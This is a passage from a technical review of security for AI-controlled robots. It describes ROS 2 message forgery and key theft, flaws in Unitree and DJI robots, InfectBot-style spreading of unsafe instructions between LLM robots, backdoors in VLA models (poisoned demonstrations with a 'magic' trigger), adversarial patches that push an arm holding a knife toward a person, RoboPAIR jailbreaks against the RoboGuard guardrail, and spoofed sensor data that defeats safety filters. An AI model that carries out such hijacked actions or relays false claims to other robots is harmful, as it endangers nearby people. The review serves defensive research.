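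This makes robots easy to build, but without further protection any program on the network can join in. Suppose a planner publishes a speed of 0.2 metres per second ten times a second, and an intruder publishes 1 metre per second a hundred times a second on the same topic. A motor node that acts on the latest message receives ten false commands for every real one. The attacker can also forge a sensor reading so that the robot's own planner chooses the wrong action.

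A foundation model can make forged messages more damaging. As Liu and colleagues explain, a corrupted message in an older robot might affect one control node. But if software turns the message into text for a language model, the model may use it as evidence in all its later reasoning. A false report that a corridor is blocked could change the route, the order of tasks and the messages the robot sends to other robots.

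SROS2, a set of security tools for ROS 2, helps developers use the security extension of DDS. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes three protections. Authentication uses digital signatures to establish each node's identity. Access control limits what each node may do and can, for example, prevent a camera node from publishing motor commands. Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages or replaying old ones. Developers have to switch these protections on and manage keys and permission files. *SROS2* (2022) explains that the original ROS was a tool for fast prototyping in which security was not a priority, and that protecting a robot remained laborious even after ROS 2 added the necessary functions.

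Many networks are also more open than their owners may realise. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites a count by the company Alias Robotics, which found more than 643 DDS services in 34 countries that anyone could reach from the internet. Other industries use DDS too, so not all of these belong to robots.

### Stolen keys

Encryption protects messages only while the keys are secret. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a common way to agree on a key, one node has a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a$, while the other has a secret number $b$ and sends $g^b$. Both calculate

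$$K = (g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^{ab}$$

where $g$ is public and the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime. An eavesdropper sees $g^a$ and $g^b$ but cannot feasibly work out $K$. If the node uses the same $a$ every time, however, an attacker can record its traffic, steal $a$ a year later and decrypt everything. Choosing a new $a$ for each session and deleting it afterwards prevents this.

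*Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) found this weakness in an early release and attributed it to the DDS security standard. Later researchers looked for ways to obtain the keys or get around them. In *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) attacked the encryption library with a spy process on the same computer and altered the configuration file that gives the location of the robot's sensitive data. Both attacks work because DDS security assumes that the operating system is trustworthy and does not keep checking it. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Deng and colleagues found three design flaws in SROS2 in 2022, including ways to keep access without authorisation.

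An attacker may get in even before the robot sends its first message. Gong and colleagues cite an attack that used a tampered SROS2 package. If the tool that creates the keys is malicious, it can send them to the attacker, and correct settings afterwards will not help.

### Two flaws in commercial robots

In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, all made by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Owners set up the robot's Wi-Fi over a Bluetooth connection. The robots encrypted this connection with the same key in every machine, so anyone who extracted the key from one robot could connect to the others. The setup program also failed to check the network name and password it received, so an attacker could hide a command in them and the robot would run it with full control of its computer.

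Bluetooth has a short range, so a distant attacker could not use the flaw directly. But *IEEE Spectrum* reported that an infected robot could automatically search for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them too. A warehouse or university laboratory might have many within range. The researchers said they contacted Unitree in May and the company stopped replying in July. After they published the flaw, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon.

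In February 2026, a flaw in DJI's servers let one owner of a robot vacuum cleaner use his own login to reach and steer other people's robots. According to *The Verge*, his laptop identified about 6,700 of them in 24 countries within nine minutes. The robots sent their messages through a central server, which checked that he was a genuine customer but did not restrict him to messages from his own robot. Encrypting the connection only kept out people who could not log in.

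DJI said that it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February that required no action from customers. *The Verge* reported that the owner could still reach thousands of robots shortly after DJI first told the publication it had solved the problem. The fault was on DJI's central servers, so it exposed every robot, but DJI could also fix it for all of them at once.

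### Robots that mislead other robots

An attacker can also spread harm between robots without infecting their software, if the robots coordinate through messages in ordinary language. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, called InfectBot. The attacker talks to only one robot, and first persuades it to adopt what looks like a coordination protocol and pass it on to the others. Once the others accept the protocol, the attacker uses it to request forbidden actions.

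The simulated robots had to patrol fixed zones in a warehouse, respect privacy in a hospital or escort dangerous cargo. The first robot directly triggered 38.5% of the 832 unsafe events, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the remaining 61.5%. In 44.2% of the events, the attack had passed through at least three steps. In the warehouse task, GPT-5.1 had a perfect score for refusing direct harmful requests, but the attack still scored 0.62 out of 1 for how far unsafe behaviour spread to the other robots.

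One explanation is that robots trust other robots on their team more than strangers. A robot may reject a visitor's claim that the boundary of its zone has moved, but accept the same claim when a teammate repeats it. Security researchers call a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf a confused deputy.

*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by mostly the same researchers, compared three ways of organising a team of robots. The robots either talked directly to each other, talked after a central planner had suggested a first plan, or sent feedback to a central planner that revised the plan. False claims led to unsafe actions in all three, so a central planner doesn't remove the problem. It also has to rely on what the robots report.

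The study also compared an attacker who could only speak to one robot with one who controlled a robot inside the team. It scored unsafe actions, giving extra weight to effects passed on through several robots, and scores can exceed 1. When the robots' instructions included safety rules, the outside attacker averaged 0.484 and the inside attacker 0.618. Without the rules, the averages were 0.645 and 0.878. The rules reduced the attacks' effect, but much of it remained. These tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3, so newer models may behave differently.

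As a defence, the researchers added a gate that records where each claim came from and looks for supporting evidence before other robots can use the claim. This reduced the violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%. If a robot reports that a box is safe to move, for example, another robot could inspect the box. But many claims are hard to check in time, particularly when only the robot making the claim can see the place it describes.

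### Signatures, identities, permissions and updates

Digital signatures would stop the intruder who publishes false speeds, because the motor node could reject messages without a valid signature. They would not stop InfectBot, because a misled robot signs its false claim with its genuine key, and a valid signature confirms only who sent the message.

Voting among robots has a similar limit. A classic result in distributed computing says that $n$ participants without signatures can reach agreement despite $f$ liars only if

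$$n \geq 3f + 1$$

A team of six robots can tolerate one that makes false claims. In InfectBot, however, uncompromised robots accept the false claim and repeat it. Five matching reports may all originate from one compromised robot, so a vote among the robots is useful only if they have made separate observations.

Each device also needs its own identity and key. With separate keys, someone who took apart one Unitree robot could not have used its key to connect to all the others. Storing the key in a protected chip makes it harder for other software on the robot to copy. But identity alone would not have protected DJI's customers, because the server identified the owner correctly and still gave him too much access.

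Under the rule of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access it needs. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner should be able to reach only that robot, a camera node should not be able to command motors, and an agent's access token should cover one task and expire soon afterwards. The rule limits the damage an attacker can do, even through a flaw that defenders haven't discovered. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent or household robot, because the developer cannot foresee every task. If the permissions are too narrow, users will probably widen them until they stop getting in the way.

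Updates repair known flaws, but OpenAI's experience with Artifactory shows that an attacker may soon find another. An update system also gives its operator power over every robot it serves. Manufacturers therefore have to sign updates, protect the signing key and stop attackers from reinstalling an old version with known flaws. A robot should install an update only in a safe state, since restarting mid-task could make it drop a load. Some robots rarely connect to a network, and others will outlast their manufacturer's support.

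### What EU law asks of manufacturers

Three EU laws require some of these measures. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must sell them without known exploitable flaws, give them secure default settings, and provide security updates for at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, including flaws in products already on the market. The other main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

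Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a physical hazard. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data, and the machine must keep evidence of interventions in that software.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality among the threats that developers must address where appropriate. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Whether Article 15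 applies to a robot depends on the robot's use and on which product laws cover it.

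## How errors grow in a robot's control loop

An attacker may use a sticker, a sentence or a stolen key to cause a robot's first wrong movement, but the harm the robot does depends on what follows. Mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next one an image classifier receives. But if a robot arm moves 2 centimetres too far to the left, its next camera image shows a different scene, and the model has to choose the next movement from there.

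Most VLAs learn by imitating human demonstrations, which mostly show the scenes that result from good movements. When a robot drifts off course, it sees scenes that were rare in its training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

### The worst case for an imitating robot

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much these mistakes can cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it in this form:

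$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the task, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's expected total cost, and $J(\pi)$ is the robot's. The error $\varepsilon$ is the average probability that the robot chooses a different action from the expert in the situations that the expert's own actions lead to.

With an error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the expected extra cost is at most $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$. If each mistake added 1 to the cost and had no effect on later steps, the expected extra cost would be only $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$.

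The robot can reach the limit of 10 because $\varepsilon$ is an average over all the steps. Suppose the robot makes a mistake with probability 0.1 at the first step and, if it stays on the expert's path, never at the other 99. The average is still 0.001. If a mistake at the first step ruins all 100 steps, the robot loses 10 steps on average. If the risk is instead 0.001 at every step, it loses about 5 on average, because a later mistake ruins fewer steps.

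The limit covers the worst case, in which the robot never recovers from a mistake, so it doesn't predict what a typical robot will do. In this example, it stops being informative once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.01, because the total cost over 100 steps cannot exceed 100 anyway. The limit also counts every departure from the expert's action as a mistake. This suits a choice between a few buttons better than the movement of an arm, which never matches a person's movement exactly.

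The proof does not require mistakes to be random, so it also covers mistakes that an attacker causes when they will do the most damage. But a developer cannot calculate a limit on the damage from an attack by putting the error rate from clean demonstrations into the formula. Those demonstrations contain no adversarial patches, and the robot may make far more mistakes when it sees one.

### Recovery and action chunks

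A robot that can recover from its mistakes adds much less extra cost. Ross and colleagues show that this extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$ if the developer measures $\varepsilon$ in the situations the robot itself reaches, and if one mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards. If $u$ is 5 steps, the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.5. If the robot drops a glass, $u$ may be as large as the number of steps left in the task.

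The DAgger training method is designed to lower a model's error in the situations it reaches through its own actions. The trained model acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the developer adds these examples to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. The original experiments used steering in a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where mistakes cause no physical damage. With a real robot, someone has to supervise it while it makes mistakes and work out the right movement for each one. The new examples also cover only the mistakes the robot made when no one was attacking it.

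Looking again can make an error shrink as well as grow. In a simple model, the robot carries over a fraction $k$ of its position error from one step to the next, and a disturbance adds $d$ each time:

$$e_{t+1} = k\,e_t + d$$

Whether a small disturbance is harmless or serious depends on how much of each error the loop carries into the next step ($k$). With a disturbance of 1 millimetre per step, an arm that corrects half its error each time ($k = 0.5$) is never more than 2 millimetres off. An arm that corrects nothing ($k = 1$) is 5 centimetres off after 50 steps. An arm that enlarges its error by 10% each time ($k = 1.1$) is more than a metre off after the same 50 steps.

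A VLA that outputs movements in chunks cannot use a new image to correct itself until the chunk is finished, so errors add up as they do with $k = 1$. If each of $K$ movements takes $\Delta$ seconds and the model needs $c$ seconds to compute the next chunk, a robot that completes every chunk may take up to

$$K\Delta + c$$

seconds to respond to something that happens just after it took an image. At ten movements a second, a chunk of 50 takes 5 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for a single movement. An attacker who corrupts one image may influence all 50 movements, and the backdoor SilentDrift uses this interval to build up a slow drift.

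But shorter chunks are not always safer. A robot that carries out 100 steps in chunks of ten makes only ten decisions, so its earlier mistakes can distort fewer later decisions. As a compromise, some robots carry out only part of a chunk before they look again.

### Whether robots fail for reasons of their own

Ma and colleagues argue that mismatches between language, planning and movement cause many of the robot failures that flaws in language models and classical control don't explain. They count false sensor readings, delayed messages, forged motor commands and disturbances amplified by feedback among the classical control flaws. Their paper is a survey, so its experimental evidence comes from other studies.

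They claim that a sensible plan can be physically unsafe. One of their examples is an order to grasp a fragile glass quickly. The plan "grasp the glass, then lift it" sounds correct at any speed, but the glass can slip if the arm accelerates too fast. Suppose the glass has a mass of 0.3 kilograms, the gripper presses on it from both sides with 5 newtons, and the friction coefficient is 0.4. Friction can then hold $2 \times 0.4 \times 5 = 4$ newtons. Lifting the glass with acceleration $a$ requires $0.3 \times (9.8 + a)$ newtons, so it slips if the arm accelerates upward at more than about 3.5 metres per second squared.

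Experiments support this claim. Ma and colleagues cite tests using the SAFEL framework, which revealed dangerous failures in logically coherent plans, and tests using EARBench, in which language-model planners often proposed hazards such as unstable placements. But these results do not show that the cause lies outside the language model. A model with more knowledge of friction might have specified a slower lift, and Ma and colleagues partly blame training text that rarely mentions contact forces.

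Ma and colleagues also claim that the same action can have different results in different states, which follows from mechanics. If the glass is wet and the friction coefficient falls to 0.3, friction can support only 3 newtons, and the glass slips at almost any acceleration. Ma and colleagues conclude that checking an action before the robot carries it out is fundamentally insufficient, which goes too far. A check based only on the command will miss the wet glass, but a check designed for glasses that may be wet can still allow a slow lift with a firmer grip. Engineers have long designed controllers for the worst case this way, although it makes them somewhat slower.

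Ma and colleagues claim that errors amplify around the loop. Ross and Bagnell's result shows mathematically that this can happen, but how often it happens has to be measured in experiments. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which a robot became much worse at finding the object named in an instruction when something partly hid it. The study shows how a chain of errors can start, but the account of how the errors then grow through planning and control rests mostly on argument. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes the same chain from a misclassified object to a dangerous action, though agreement between the two surveys doesn't show how common it is.

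A robot's components rarely pass on how uncertain their outputs are. A detector that locates a cup with low confidence may send the planner only the position, just as it would for a clear view. The planner then has no basis for slowing the arm or taking another look.

Finally, Ma and colleagues claim that steps that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. A robot may switch on a hob and later put a plastic bowl on it. Either step could be safe without the other, so checking each separately may miss the danger. They cite a study called SafeMind, which found long tasks that violated safety rules although the individual actions met them.

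The argument also applies to components, not only steps. The language model chooses a goal that fits the request, the planner looks for a short path, and the controller follows it accurately. If the user mentioned that the cup holds hot tea, that warning can be lost when the planner passes only coordinates to the controller. The controller may then follow the path perfectly at a speed that spills the tea. This is a convincing argument about how such systems can fail, but it does not establish how many real failures have this cause.

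Researchers could test the central claim by collecting robot failures, repeating them with a better language model and then with a better controller, and counting how many remain after both improvements. Ma and colleagues cite experiments that locate failures at different stages but do not include this comparison. The result would also depend on definitions, because one researcher may call ignorance of friction a flaw in the language model and another may call it a mismatch. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that testing each component alone will miss some failures of the whole robot.

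### From accepting a request to carrying it out

Attack studies have the same problem if they measure success at only one component. Suppose a robot's language model accepts a harmful request in 90% of trials. It produces an executable plan in 60% of those cases, and the robot completes 50% of the executable plans. Physical success is then

$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.27$$

A study that counts accepted requests would report a 90% success rate, while one that counts completed actions would report 27%. Multiplying the rates does not require the stages to be independent, because each rate is measured only on trials that passed the previous stage. Many jailbreaks fail because the robot cannot execute the output, so RoboPAIR and *POEX* check whether it can.

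Some of the other 73% of trials can also cause harm. In 10% of all trials the model refuses, and in 36% it accepts but produces no executable plan. In the remaining 27%, the robot starts the harmful task but fails to finish it. A robot that drops a knife on the way to its victim, for example, may still injure someone.

The physical success rate can also rise without any change in the language model. If engineers improve the arm so that it completes 90% of executable plans, the rate rises from 27% to about 49%. A refusal test would show no difference. Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to trace an attack through the plan and the action to the final state of the surroundings.

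### A common benchmark for attacks on VLAs

Studies of VLAs often count any failed task as a successful attack, even if the arm only misses a cup. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, separated three outcomes: the task fails, the arm stays still throughout, or the arm carries out a whole sequence of movements that the attacker chose. They ran existing attacks on three models in the LIBERO simulator, since most of these attacks had previously been tried only on OpenVLA. These are some of the average success rates:

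| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that forces a chosen movement value | Task fails | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% |
| Optimised text in the instruction | Arm stays still | 79.1% | 6.9% | 0% |
| BadVLA with red mug | Task fails | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| BackdoorVLA | Arm carries out the attacker's sequence | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

Attacks on the finished model worked best on OpenVLA, so results from OpenVLA alone overstate how easy VLAs in general are to attack. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model turns movements into tokens, which OpenVLA does in the simplest way. The BadVLA backdoor worked almost equally well on all three models.

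In their own attack, BackdoorVLA, they poisoned 4% of the demonstrations with a trigger that combined an object, such as a popcorn container, with the word "magic" in the instruction. They replaced the movements in these demonstrations with a sequence from another task in the same data set. Success therefore measures how precisely an attacker can control the arm, and the chosen sequence need not be harmful.

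On LIBERO-10, the group with the longest tasks, BackdoorVLA's success rate averaged only 28%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of tasks and the small number of demonstrations. Growing errors may be another reason, because an attacker who wants a particular result has to keep the arm on course for the whole sequence. The same errors help an attacker who only wants the robot to fail.

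Li and colleagues warn that failure rates include mistakes the model would have made anyway. In their tests, SpatialVLA failed 82.8% of LIBERO-10 runs with one patch in view, but the backdoored versions of SpatialVLA failed 77% to 86% of runs on the same tasks with no trigger present. Unless the poisoned training made those versions much worse, the patch may have had little or no effect.

The tests on a real arm, over 200 trials, raise the same question. With a printed patch, π0-FAST failed 42.5% of the time. In BackdoorVLA, the robot carried out the attacker's sequence in 50% of trials, but the backdoored model completed only 60% of ordinary tasks without the trigger. If the clean model also completed no more than 60%, the patch added very little to its usual failures. BackdoorVLA's 50% is more convincing, because a robot is unlikely to carry out the attacker's whole sequence by accident.

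### Measuring harm by distance, speed and contact

Even a robot that follows the attacker's plan may not endanger anyone. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, instead defined success as breaking a physical safety limit. They based the limits on ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work near people. An arm that holds a dangerous tool must keep a minimum distance from any person:

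$$\lVert x^{\text{arm}}_t - x^{\text{human}}_t \rVert_2 > T_{\text{critical}}$$

Under the other limits, the arm and the objects it moves must stay below set speeds, and the robot must not touch anything on a list of forbidden objects. Letting go too early also counts as a violation in tasks such as handing someone a hot drink.

The benchmark has nine simulated tasks, three for each kind of violation. The attacker can read the model's weights and alter its camera images, for example on their way to a cloud server. A separate "attack leader" model looks at each image and chooses a direction in which to push the arm. The attacker then uses projected gradient descent to compute an image perturbation that produces this movement. The targets were Baku and ACT, two robot models much smaller than OpenVLA. Each task had 20 test runs, and the table averages the results over three tasks:

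| Violation | Limit | Example task | Baku | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Distance between a person and a dangerous tool | Cut an apple with a knife | 83% | 60% |
| Dangerous | Speed, or early release of an object | Place a cup on a plate | 60% | 43% |
| Risky | Contact with forbidden objects | Pour wine into a cup | 53% | 47% |

Averaged over both models, the rates are 72%, 52% and 50%. The paper's introduction gives 52%, 67% and 50%, which does not match its detailed results. Rates for individual tasks ranged from 10% to 100%.

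*ANNIE* shows that failing a task and causing danger are different outcomes. When ACT was placing a cup on a plate, the attack reduced its task success to zero but caused a safety violation in only 20% of runs. When Baku was putting an apple on a plate, the attack reduced task success by only a fifth but caused violations in 70% of runs. Counting only failed tasks would make the attack on ACT look worse, even though the attack on Baku caused violations more often.

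In tests on ACT, the rate of violations varied with the attacker's choice of movement. Pushing the arm in random directions caused violations in 10% of runs, pushing it in a fixed direction towards the person caused them in 30%, and following the attack leader caused them in 50%. Perturbations computed on a substitute model succeeded only 10% of the time, so the attack depends heavily on access to the weights. The attack leader also needed about 240 demonstrations of each task and worked poorly on tasks it had not seen.

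The timing of the altered images also mattered. In one task, altering every image always caused a violation, and so did altering about one in three if the attacker concentrated on the early part of the movement. Altering every second or third image at regular intervals caused violations less often. This fits the idea that early errors do more damage, though one task is weak evidence.

Huang and colleagues also tried the attack on a real arm that held a knife and had to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the knife turned towards a nearby person and approached them. The researchers had computed the movements from recorded images and then replayed them, so the arm did not respond to new images as it moved. The test therefore shows that the attacked model's commands are dangerous on real hardware, but not whether feedback would have corrected them or made them worse.

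Physical limits miss some kinds of harm. A robot that slowly and gently hands a child a bottle of cleaning fluid may stay within every limit on distance, speed and contact. A single minimum distance is also a simplification, because the distance a robot needs depends on how quickly it can react. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in half a second and 8 metres in the 5 seconds a robot may take to finish a chunk of 50 movements.

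## Checks between a robot's plan and its motion

The limits on distance, speed and contact that *ANNIE* used to measure harm can also prevent it. An engineer can set them as numbers in a runtime check, a component separate from the model that compares each plan or movement with the limits before the robot carries it out. The check doesn't have to recognise an attack, so the same rule blocks a command to drive into a person whether it results from a jailbreak or a backdoor.

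Chatbots mostly lack this defence because nobody can write a formula that identifies harmful sentences, whereas the harm a robot can do often depends on quantities that sensors can measure. CaMeL provides a similar defence for software agents by checking their tool calls against policies.

### Checking a plan against rules

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots whose planner is a language model. The designer gives RoboGuard a few rules in plain words, such as "do not harm anyone", and a list of the functions the robot can call. While the robot works, RoboGuard also receives the robot's map, which records places, the routes between them and the objects near each place.

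A rule in plain words is too vague for a program to enforce. RoboGuard therefore uses a second language model to work out what each rule means on the current map. This model never receives the user's messages, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner does not reach it. It writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". $G$ means "always" and $F$ means "now or at some later point". If a person is standing in region 2, the model might write

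$$G\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region}_2)$$

which forbids the robot from ever going there. A rule against blocking a doorway could become

$$G\big(\text{goto}(\text{door}) \rightarrow F\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{door})\big)$$

so the robot may enter the doorway but must later go somewhere else.

Ordinary software then turns the constraints into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each action in the plan. A plan passes if it ends in a state that counts as safe. The plan "hall, door, office" passes, but "hall, door" fails because it leaves the robot in the doorway. When a plan fails, RoboGuard withholds it and enforces the constraints instead.

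Ravichandran and colleagues prove that no plan that breaks the constraints can pass. The proof doesn't cover the step where the second model turns rules into constraints. If that model fails to identify a hammer as a possible weapon, it writes no constraint about the hammer, and a plan to fetch it for an attack can pass.

They tested RoboGuard with three rules, on respecting privacy, not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas. The attacker wanted one of seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. With ten wordings of each and three kinds of simulated surroundings, this gave 210 trials per attack. The table shows how often the attacker got an unsafe plan carried out:

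| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request presented as a film role | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the planner alone | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, attacker learns whether each plan passed | – | 2.5% |
| The same, and attacker sees the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, and attacker sees the constraints but not the map | – | 3.8% |
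| The same, and attacker sees both | – | 5.2% |

The paper's headline figure of under 3% therefore leaves out the two best-informed attackers. All the harmless tasks still succeeded. On maps of an office building, removing the second model's step-by-step reasoning raised RoboPAIR's success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

These attackers were not very strong. RoboPAIR had five rounds to improve each prompt, far fewer than were used in the searches that broke most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In the later RoboJailBench tests, RoboPAIR succeeded far more often against RoboGuard, and conceptual deception nearly always succeeded. The set-ups differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that 2.3% is optimistic for other robots and requests.

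Ravichandran and colleagues also tested RoboGuard on a real wheeled robot, Clearpath's Jackal. RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. With 35 trials, the true success rate with RoboGuard on could be as high as about 8%. In one trial, the attacker told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. When the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that stopped it from approaching.

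### A speed limit that depends on distance

RoboGuard controls where a robot goes but not how fast it moves, and it needs a plan to check, which many VLAs never produce. A control barrier function works on the movement itself. In one dimension, it limits a robot's approach speed $v$ to a constant times its distance beyond a safety margin:

$$v \leq k\,(d-m)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $m$ the margin. With $k$ = 1 per second, a distance of 1.5 metres and a margin of 0.5 metres, the limit is 1 metre per second. At 1 metre it is 0.5 metres per second, and at the margin it is zero. A robot that always moves at the limit slows down smoothly:

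$$d(t)-m = \big(d(0)-m\big)\,e^{-kt}$$

After one second it is 37 centimetres from the margin, and after three seconds 5 centimetres. It gets closer and closer but never crosses.

For an arm that moves in several directions, engineers define a function $h$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge. In the example, $h = d-m$. A filter then looks for the command closest to the one the model chose, $u_{\text{model}}$, that does not let $h$ fall too fast:

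$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{model}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x) \geq -k\,h(x)$$

If the limit is 1 metre per second, the filter leaves a model's command of 0.8 unchanged and reduces a command of 1.5 to 1.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts such a filter, AEGIS, after the VLA π0.5. At the start, a vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its position and shape. AEGIS encloses the object in one egg-shaped volume and the robot's gripper in another, and keeps the two volumes apart.

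In 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the arm knocked over fewer things, but on the longest tasks it fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observe that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training, where the model may behave erratically.

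Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the cameras locate it correctly and the volume encloses all of it. Almost a third of the runs still had a collision, even without an attacker. They attribute these collisions mainly to errors in identifying and enclosing the obstacle, such as choosing the wrong object or underestimating its size. The filter also doesn't protect the rest of the arm, so the elbow can hit something the gripper avoids.

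### When the measured distance is false

Suppose an attacker spoofs a sensor or forges a message inside the robot, adding 1 metre to the distance the filter receives. When the robot reaches the margin, 0.5 metres from the obstacle, the filter calculates with 1.5 metres and still allows 1 metre per second. At contact, it calculates with 1 metre and allows 0.5 metres per second. The filter applies its rule correctly at every step but fails to prevent the collision, because any such check depends on accurate state data.

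If engineers know that a measured distance $\hat d$ is wrong by at most $e$, they can subtract the possible error in advance:

$$v \leq k\,(\hat d-e-m)$$

This gives a guarantee up to a stated size of error, like the certified radius of an image classifier. But to cover a forgery of 1 metre, the robot would have to stay 1.5 metres away from everything whenever its measurements were correct, which would prevent a robot arm from picking up a cup.

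RoboGuard has the same weakness. If an attacker keeps a person off the map, RoboGuard has nothing to forbid, as at the start of the Jackal trial. Ravichandran and colleagues say that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures. Some attackers in their tests could see the map, but none could change it, so the 5.2% figure does not cover this case.

Liu and colleagues recommend recording the source of each fact a robot has about its surroundings and checking that fact against other sensors and earlier measurements. They found that researchers more often use these facts, known as the robot's world state, to make safety decisions than study how an attacker could corrupt them.

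### World models as safety predictors

A robot can't use a distance limit to predict that a stack of plates will fall if it pulls out the bottom one. It can instead simulate several actions in a world model, and a check can reject those with dangerous predicted results. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action appear safe.

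Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, describe two ways to cause such errors by changing a camera image slightly. They study world models with two parts, an encoder $E$ that turns an image into a short list of numbers and a predictor that calculates how those numbers change after an action. In the attack they call state hallucination, the attacker makes the current image look to the encoder like an image of a different situation:

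$$\min_{x'} \; D\big(E(x_{\text{target}}),\, E(x')\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the real image, $x'$ the altered one and $D$ a measure of distance. If the target image showed an empty corridor, the world model would predict a safe drive even if someone was standing in the corridor. The effect is the same as that of the forged metre, but a person looking at the image would hardly notice the change.

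In the other attack, a dynamic shift, the model still has usable information about where the robot is but predicts the result of the wrong action. For example, given the action "stop", it may predict what would follow from "speed up". This can also corrupt training, because a robot that practises inside the world model learns the wrong action for each situation.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that a better predictor cannot compensate for a weak encoder. If the encoder produces the same numbers for two situations, the predictor must give the same answer for both, and it will be wrong for one of them whenever the action has different results. They therefore trained the encoders adversarially and report that this made four families of world models significantly more robust. Their attacker can read the model's weights and alter the image directly, so a printed pattern might be less effective.

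World models for driving can take inputs other than images. In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer2, which generate traffic videos from detailed road maps and boxes marking vehicle positions. Small changes to the map and box data made a green light turn red or a vehicle vanish, while individual frames still looked normal.

With a chosen target, the attack succeeded in 55% of DriveDreamer2 videos according to human raters, but in only 30% according to GPT-5. Guo and colleagues think GPT-5 relied too much on the appearance of single frames, so an operator who uses a language model to screen generated videos may miss many altered ones. An attack counted as successful if it had a high average score for damage to objects, physical logic and driving decisions, so not every success would endanger a car.

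The measured effect on driving was small. The average error of the planned path rose from 0.29 to 0.33 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0.15% to 0.19%. Both figures come from comparing planned paths with recorded traffic, so they do not capture how one mistake would affect the car's later driving. Guo and colleagues did not use the world model to approve or block actions, so the experiment shows that its predictions can be corrupted but not how often a safety check based on them would fail.

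Some attacks may be easier to notice. *BadWorld* (2026) reports that slightly altered images can make predicted videos collapse or stop following the chosen actions. A robot could reject a prediction that has visibly collapsed, but it would then have no prediction to act on.

### Training a robot to avoid harm

Developers can also try to make the model itself choose safer movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a VLA by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives rewards for good results. They added a separate cost for unsafe ones and a limit $b$ on its average:

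$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \leq b$$

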